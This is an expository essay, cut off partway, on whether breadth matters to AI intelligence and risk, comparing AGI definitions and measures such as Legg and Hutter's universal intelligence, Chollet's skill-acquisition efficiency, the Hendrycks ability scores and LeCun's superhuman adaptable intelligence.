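# Narrow and general AI systems: whether breadth matters to intelligence and to risk

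## What makes an AI system narrow or general

The breadth, or generality, of an AI system is the range of different tasks it can handle. This is separate from its ability, which is how difficult those tasks can be. A narrow system, such as a chess program, performs well in one field or a few, and cannot take up another until people rebuild or retrain it. A general system performs, or can learn to perform, tasks across many unrelated fields. Many systems fall in between. A language model, for example, can write about cookery, contract law and calculus, so it is far broader than a chess program, though perhaps not as broad as a person.

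*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to two origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper to describe machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, published in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor. "Narrow AI" refers to programs that do one thing, and the term makes little sense without the contrast with general AI.

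The 2007 book defined AGI as a system with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. This definition combines at least three properties: breadth, adaptability (how quickly and efficiently a system learns a new task) and agency (how far it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step). Later definitions separate these properties in different ways. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Murray Shanahan's definition is based on the range of tasks a machine can learn. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI because of their breadth alone.

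An AI system's generality can mean how many tasks it can do now, how many it could learn, or how much of the world it has information about and can act on. The same system can score high on one of these and low on another.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using knowledge of chess that came from people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of this type work. The program scores a position by adding up weighted features that human experts devised, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It then searches a vast tree of possible continuations for the line that leads to the best score. Adapting such a program to another game takes a great deal of human work.

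AlphaZero, the system that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, starts from the rules and no advice on how to play well. A neural network takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays itself to the end of a game, records the actual result z, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

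l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

None of the formula's three terms is specific to chess. The first grows when the forecast was wrong, the second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those the search reached, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

The team ran this procedure on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost identical settings, and trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained networks won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, beat Elmo 90 to 8 with two draws, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program 60 to 40.

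Deep Blue is narrow however the question is framed, but the literature disagrees about AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, presents it as the first proof that a program can be "general *and* strong", while Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow AI. Both are right, because the book is describing the learning method and Morris and colleagues are describing the trained networks. The method covers three games and could probably learn more of the same kind, but each trained network plays only one, and the chess network cannot even output a move in Go.

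In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander distinguishes the learner from the player it becomes. He points out that the learner could not invent rockets, since rocketry is not a board game that a program can play against itself. He concludes that the narrow/general distinction is "a spook", useful as terminology but misleading if taken for a real division. That seems a little too strong, since the distinction works well enough once one specifies whether it applies to a trained system or to the method that produced it.

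AlphaZero's adaptability is also less impressive than the four-hour figure suggests. The self-play ran on 5,000 specialised processors, and people still had to encode each game's board and rules. Alexander remarks that humans get good at chess after a few thousand games, while programs need vastly more.

Learning two more games did not change how much of the world AlphaZero could know about and act on. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts environments into simulated ones, which operators can often reset; mediated ones, where a system affects the outside world only through people who act on its outputs; and physical ones, where it acts on material things directly and some effects are irreversible. The paper puts AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in the simulated group. Every version of AlphaZero belongs there too.

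### Optimising for a task and generalising to a new one

AlphaZero needed fresh training for every game. Another system might use what it learned on one task to do well on another straight away, which researchers call transfer. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, based his account of general intelligence on this contrast in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on the risks of AGI. Under what he calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. He compares it to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which people still have to design each application. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system can handle new tasks after little or no training on them.

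His example of the latter was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word of a text, and it then set records on many other language tasks without further training on them. He argues that people work this way too, because evolution and childhood prepared us with tasks quite unlike the ones we do for a living.

In 2020, Ngo predicted that the task-based approach would work well wherever training data is plentiful, as in driving, and possibly for most of medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company offers much less data, because there are few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate an industry, with its competitors and governments, a billion times over. Ngo thought a machine that did the job well would most likely have learned its skills on other tasks, but allowed that a "herculean" effort might train a system for such work directly.

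"AGI Safety from First Principles" treats the task-based and generalization-based approaches to AI as ends of a spectrum, because how we divide work into tasks is partly arbitrary. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, then faced opponents with other styles of play. We can count this as one task, or as two with transfer between them. Either way, the two are very similar, and people can handle tasks that differ much more from what they were trained on.

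In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo describes three aspects of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He suspects they go together, because a system can memorise its way through a narrow domain but not through wide variety, scarce data or long stretches of time. That may be true of systems about as general as humans, but less general systems can have one without another. AlphaZero's method, for example, learned several games but learned each very inefficiently.

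### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance and breadth. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent English writers. Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard of performance. To be rated general, a system must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, which they say include learning new skills.

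| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
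| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

The general column describes the language models of September 2023, not later ones. Whether a system counts as narrow depends partly on which of its tasks are considered. Morris and colleagues judged the 2023 models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so their full table lists language models twice, as emerging AGI and as competent narrow AI "for a subset of tasks".

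The scheme does not specify which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to settle claims about AGI, credits the scheme with making generality an explicit axis but finds that it has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a more basic objection: breadth comes in degrees, and two columns cannot show them. (This is a complaint about the table more than the definition behind it, since a range of tasks is already a matter of degree.) Above a zero point for systems that can do nothing, they propose five levels:

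- G.1, single speciality: the system masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its skill even to close relatives.
- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a family of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: it works across domains that call for different cognitive abilities, for instance linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4, majority task domain mastery: it works across most domains of human cognitive work.
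- G.5, fully general: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

They place AlphaGo at G.1. A single AlphaZero network would presumably also be at G.1, while the learning method looks more like G.2. The scale improves on a binary at the bottom but is coarse higher up, since G.3 covers anything from two or three domains to just under half of them. It also inherits Ngo's problem of who decides where one domain stops and the next begins. Its levels don't match those of Morris and colleagues either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the two schemes and notes that Morris and colleagues grade systems by the minimum performance they reach across tasks, while the G scale grades them by the number and variety of tasks they master. A system could therefore move up one scale without moving up the other.

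Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the columns with a profile. The profile shows how a system compares on each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system might beat most people on nine faculties and fail badly at the tenth, which a single label would hide. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

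### Why agency is a separate property

Breadth is different from autonomy, and a system can have either without much of the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car at level 4 of 5 for autonomy, because it picks routes and avoids obstacles in real traffic without a driver, but only G.2 for breadth, because all it does is drive. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, which answers questions but cannot take any action online by itself, at level 2 for autonomy and G.3 for breadth. The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the order of the two systems on each scale seems hard to dispute.

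Designers also help decide how autonomous a system is. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale because greater capability makes more independent uses possible but doesn't require them. A company could build an AGI and still choose not to let it act alone. Lassiter and Bent report a similar view from other researchers, that developers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability.

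Breadth and agency are not entirely separate. Morris and colleagues think the more independent roles may only work well for a system that can judge when to ask a human for help, and they count that skill towards generality. Ngo's third angle, coherent action over long periods, is hard to assign to either property. So the two may well tend to increase together in practice, but a claim about the dangers of one does not automatically apply to the other.

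### The two questions

These distinctions matter in two disputes. The first is whether breadth is part of intelligence. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whereas Yann LeCun and his colleagues reject the notion of AGI and regard breadth as the wrong measure. The second is whether a system confined to one field can be as dangerous as a general one if it learns its knowledge, as AlphaZero did, instead of receiving it from people, as Deep Blue did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider highly specialised agents unlikely to cause systemic effects across several sectors. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at the highest levels of general AI, and expect harm from narrow systems to come more from how people use them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and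 superintelligence and build something else. Kaj Sotala's idea of a "crucial capability", by contrast, is that a single ability of the right kind could give a system or its user enough power to cause a catastrophe.

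## The view that intelligence means success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is the best-known definition that makes breadth part of intelligence. They based it on psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, then turned it into a formula meant to apply to any machine. By "agent" they mean anything that acts and gets information back, whether a person, a fly or a program.

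### How Legg and Hutter reached the definition

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn wrote of a capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham of an organism's ability to solve new problems. In all ten, Legg and Hutter found an individual that deals with something outside itself, has some aim at which it can succeed or fail, and does not fully know its situation beforehand. Breadth comes from this uncertainty, because an individual that cannot know what it will face has to be able to cope with a range of situations.

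The ten agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked them for their similar outlook. The same paper lists others that do not mention range, such as Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking". Legg and Hutter reject Terman's because it then requires a definition of "abstract thinking". They gathered many more in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, counts 71 definitions in Legg's catalogue and dismisses the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts". So the sentence is a fair summary of one tradition in psychology, but it isn't evidence that experts agree.

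### The formula

To make the sentence precise, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and its environment as exchanging signals. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

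The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

where:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
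- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen reference computer. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

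A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it by repeating one instruction. No short program can print an irregular string of the same length, so its K is high.

The sum needs weights because E is infinite, and a total weight can't be spread equally over infinitely many things. Legg and Hutter justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, since it concerns performance averaged equally over all possible problems.

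Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It is superb at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. They are also unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain processes information from human senses. They allow that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

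No computer can work out K in general, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a test of it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) sets out to turn the same idea into a practical test, and describes that step as "not straightforward".

### A worked example with two environments

Suppose that only two environments existed, A and B. A has K = 3 and therefore a weight of 1/8, and B has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each.

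| Complexities | Weight of A | Weight of B | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| A = 5, B = 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.078 |

In the first row, the specialist wins comfortably. The generalist would have to earn more than 0.8 in both environments to beat it. In the second row, the agents are the same but the environments' complexities are swapped, and the specialist loses. A generalist that earned more than 0.2 in both environments would beat it.

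The formula has no separate term for breadth. If two environments had equal weight, a specialist that scored 1 in one and 0 in the other would tie with a generalist that scored one half in both. Breadth raises an agent's score only because the weight is spread across many environments, so an agent that can succeed in only one gains nothing from the rest. How much it loses depends on the weights. Even if a program for chess fitted into 100 bits, which seems generous, chess would have a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. Deep Blue's low score is due more to this tiny weight than to any penalty for being narrow.

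### How far the reference computer can distort the scores

The swap in the example could happen because K depends on the language in which people write the programs. A language with a built-in command for chess has a tiny program for chess. Legg and Hutter knew this, but argued that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the computer changes K by at most the length of that program. They expected the choice of computer to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the computers were simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose among them.

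A fixed number of bits can still make a large difference, because the weights are powers of two. A change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. In the example, a change of two bits in each direction was enough to reverse the ranking.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of weights can distort an agent's score. They describe an environment in which one opening action brings full reward forever and another brings none, and they choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total. Every agent that opens with the good action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that opens with the bad one scores below 0.001, even if it excels in every other environment.

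Another of their constructions starts from any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. They design an environment that acts normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the reference computer makes this environment's program short enough, the environment dominates the sum, and an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as you like.

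Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot be built, to get the highest possible score. But if AIXI is defined using one reference computer and scored using another, its score can fall as close to the minimum as you like. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can say which computer is the right one.

These results are about what some computer could do, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the computers in their constructions unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of "natural". They describe one attempt to rank computers by how easily each can imitate the others, but it can be proved that no stable ranking of this kind exists. Requiring the computer to have a short translation into some standard one doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard.

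Deep Blue would probably score below a broad learner whichever ordinary programming language was used to set the weights. A ranking of two broad systems with different strengths is much less reliable, because a modest change in the weights could reverse it.

Other critics accept the definition but reject how the measure weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments, but finds no merit in the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the bias towards simple environments. The measure is supposed to cover all environments, but those with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

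Breadth may still be part of intelligence, but mathematics alone cannot settle which kinds of breadth count. The weights given to different environments have to be chosen on other grounds.

### Yudkowsky: optimisation across domains, divided by its cost

The LessWrong Wiki gives Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes the system prefers, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many fields. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, treats Legg and Hutter's definition as expressing the same concept of "optimization power".

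People disagree, though, about whether a definition of intelligence should include efficiency. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky argued in an October 2008 post that intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. By the second measure, Deep Blue scores much lower, because people had put so much optimisation into it before it played a move.

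Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include limits on resources in a definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their formula does favour agents that need little data, however much computation they use, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning.

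The rat example seems right about how people use the word "intelligence", but Yudkowsky's ratio is useful for a different purpose, working out how much of a success is due to the system and how much to its makers. His definition doesn't list or weight domains, so it can't be used to rank two systems that are good at different things.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of the system's own intelligence.

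Chess shows why people find this hard to accept. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program may play well without that ability. In Chollet's view, the intelligence then belongs to the researchers who wrote the program.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and takes four things into account:

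- scope, the range of tasks in question;
- generalisation difficulty, roughly how far those tasks differ from what the system has already met;
- priors, the knowledge that the system starts with;
- experience, the practice that it gets.

If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both do poorly by this standard, Deep Blue because it relied on so much built-in knowledge and AlphaZero because it needed so much practice.

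Chollet also grades systems by how far they can generalise beyond familiar situations. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position does not generalise at all. An image classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, across a whole field of activity. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he thought only living things could do it. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation within the range of tasks that people meet, and does not think AI should aim at every possible task. Human life therefore determines which tasks matter in his account, as the reference computer does in Legg and Hutter's.

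*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. There is some reason for this doubt. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and the answer depends on whether intelligence means how fast the child learns or what it can do today. Chollet's definition favours the child, but the adult's kind of intelligence also matters to anyone asking what a system can do this year.

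### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They spell out versatility using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together.

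The framework gives ten abilities ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. Anyone can carry out the assessment by hand with suitable tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, did as follows:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
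| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These figures don't show how capable the systems of late 2026 are, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, takes its machine scores from this table. According to that paper, the ten abilities come from McGrew's list of sixteen broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, because they wanted to measure only the mind.

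The equal weights are open to the same kind of complaint as Legg and Hutter's unequal ones. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage. It would collect nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. GPT-5 had exactly this gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores at all. (It gives GPT-5's total as 58, though the ten scores above add up to 57.)

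An average lets a high score in one ability make up for a total lack of another, as Legg and Hutter's sum does for environments. A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, is zero if any score is zero, so it would give GPT-5 zero because of its memory. In the example with two environments, it would give the specialist 0 and the generalist 0.5 whatever the reference computer, provided that both environments counted equally. Anyone who thinks breadth is valuable in itself, and not just as a way of collecting more reward, probably needs a measure of this sort. But a system that did nine things brilliantly and lacked a tenth ability would also score zero, which is hard to accept.

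Chollet would object for a different reason. He argues that tests of generality should exclude abilities that come from experience, such as reading and writing, and focus on those that help a system acquire new skills. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. The task closest to his idea of intelligence may be "adaptation", in which the system is told whether each attempt to sort cards was right and must infer the unstated rule. GPT-5 did not earn the one point out of 100 assigned to this task.

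### Understanding and stored solutions

One reason to include breadth in the definition of intelligence is that it seems to distinguish understanding from a stored solution. Chollet quotes Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people or better, but would inevitably fail at others, and so reveal that they did not act from understanding.

Legg and Hutter do not rely on this argument. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up its answers in a huge table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would not care how it did so. A table can in fact score very well on their measure. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough opening steps, because later rewards count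 for so little.

The table would be impractically large. Even if the environment could return only two different signals at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ entries. A practical version of the argument therefore still holds, because a stored solution takes more resources as situations become more varied, until learning a general rule takes fewer.

But the argument fails when the developers know the situations in advance. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that the developer of such a program solves the puzzles and the program merely holds the solution. Adding more tasks does not help if developers can prepare for each one, and he makes the same complaint about collections of language tests and video games. He would accept only tasks that neither the system nor its developers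 have met. This standard relies on novelty more than breadth, which helps mainly by making preparation harder.

A lack of breadth also does not prove that a system relies on stored solutions. AlphaZero's chess network is narrow, but it plays well in positions that it never encountered in training and that no person prepared for it. Chollet would rightly call this local generalisation, but it is still different in kind from looking up answers in a table.

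### Situations nobody has tested

The other reason is that breadth predicts how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They add that a high universal intelligence score implies good performance in most simple and moderately complex environments.

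This kind of prediction works for people because someone who does well on one sort of mental test tends to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this pattern. A few hours of testing can therefore forecast performance at school and in other demanding pursuits.

Machines need not follow the same pattern. Legg and Hutter warn that a test designed for people assumes the test-taker is not a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of question. A machine built that way could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. GPT-5's scores also suggest that machines can differ from people, since it got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The ten abilities come from correlations among people, and a machine that does well on nine of them may lack whatever links them to the tenth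 in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore describes the framework's breadth as coverage of several domains, without a requirement to transfer to new conditions, but credits the fixed list with preventing a system from passing on a favourable subset of tasks.

The universal intelligence score has a related weakness. An agent could fail completely in an environment of complexity 100 and lose at most 2^(−100) from its score, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee success in any particular complex environment. Many real situations are presumably complex in this sense.

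Legg and Hutter's plan for a practical test offers a better basis for prediction. They suggest generating environments at random, trying the agent in each one and weighting each result by the length of the program that defines the environment. Results from a random sample support an estimate of the agent's average performance in untested environments, much as a poll of a few thousand voters supports an estimate for a country. The estimate holds only for environments from the same source. Kasparov's advantage under new rules is easy to believe because people have watched players adapt to variants of chess. A long list of past successes is weaker evidence of how a machine will handle a kind of problem that no one has sampled, unless there is some reason to think that the same underlying ability produced them all.

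## The view that breadth is the wrong measure

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's best-known AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for general ability, because nothing has it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, makes the fullest recent case for this view. It argues that human intelligence is specialised, that no system with finite resources could be truly general, and that AI researchers should aim to build systems that learn useful tasks quickly.

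They call this target superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress towards SAI by how fast a system learns new skills.

### Magnus Carlsen and the illusion of generality

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, handle small objects and think abstractly, or that humans can specialise in anything, from surgery to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans do and then cite humans as the model of it. In their view, we evolved to survive in the physical world, and we feel general only because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Humans are poor at echolocation, for instance, which bats use to find their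 way.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is not actually good at chess, because computers play far better and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. In their view, humans in general are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest of us. LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to the brain lacking the speed and memory to search a large tree of possible moves.

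This is a good argument against treating the best human performance as a ceiling, but it is about ability rather than breadth. Carlsen's range of skills would be just as wide if every computer beat him at chess. The example also fits poorly with the paper's own measure, which is how quickly a player learns. By that measure, Carlsen compares very well with AlphaZero, which needed far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

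### Two axes and three tests

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One is whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. SAI requires a system to be able to learn anything important, whether or not humans can do it.

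They then apply three tests. A definition should be feasible, meaning that some system could in principle satisfy it. It should be consistent, so that a definition that claims to be general really is. And it should be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that all the well-known definitions fail at least one test:

| Definition | Test failed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Feasible | The range includes everything computable |
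| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Feasible | It requires performance, not adaptation, over too many tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Consistent | He admits that human thinking is general only in a limited sense |
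| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Consistent | It leaves out physical tasks and those beyond humans |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

The consistency test is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since people who think humans are general may aim only to copy them. That warning is fair, but it supports choosing a better range of tasks rather than ignoring range.

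The feasibility test seems misapplied to Legg and Hutter's score. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks to learn would have almost no energy for each. This assumes that the system divides its energy evenly and that learning one task never helps with another. The argument also treats the score's maximum as a target. A stopwatch is useful even though nobody will ever run 100 metres in no time, and the score can likewise rank two systems that are both far from the maximum.

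Their case on the third test is better. A definition based on learning gives researchers something to measure, the time a system takes to learn a new task, while a definition based on performance needs an ever-longer list of benchmarks. But SAI does not fully pass this test either, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, a question they call "largely orthogonal" to their argument. Until someone answers that question, nobody can say which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn.

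### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that generality is infeasible. The best-known of its several versions, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, is about learning from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues state it for problems with yes/no answers in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023): averaged over all such problems, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of the unseen examples right.

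Suppose a learner has seen ten examples, all with the answer "yes", and must guess the answers to two more. The theorem treats the four possible pairs of answers as equally likely, whatever the learner has seen. The table shows how many answers each strategy gets right.

| True answers | Guesses yes, yes | Guesses yes, no | Guesses no, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
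| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

A learner that predicts that the pattern will continue does no better than one that predicts that it will break. This is true however many examples they have seen, because each unseen answer is in effect a coin toss, independent of the earlier ones.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. He replaced their infinite set of environments with finite state machines, each of which has a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for each combination of state and agent action. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and allowed only machines that never return to a state they have left. Under these conditions,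 every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly capable agent and one that acts at random both score 0.5.

For any state and action, the proof pairs two machines that are identical except that one gives a reward of 1 there and the other gives 0. Neither machine has been in that state before, so the agent's experience up to that point is the same in both. The agent therefore cannot predict which reward is coming, and it is equally likely to take that action in both machines. Every 1 that an agent collects in one machine is matched by a 0 in another.

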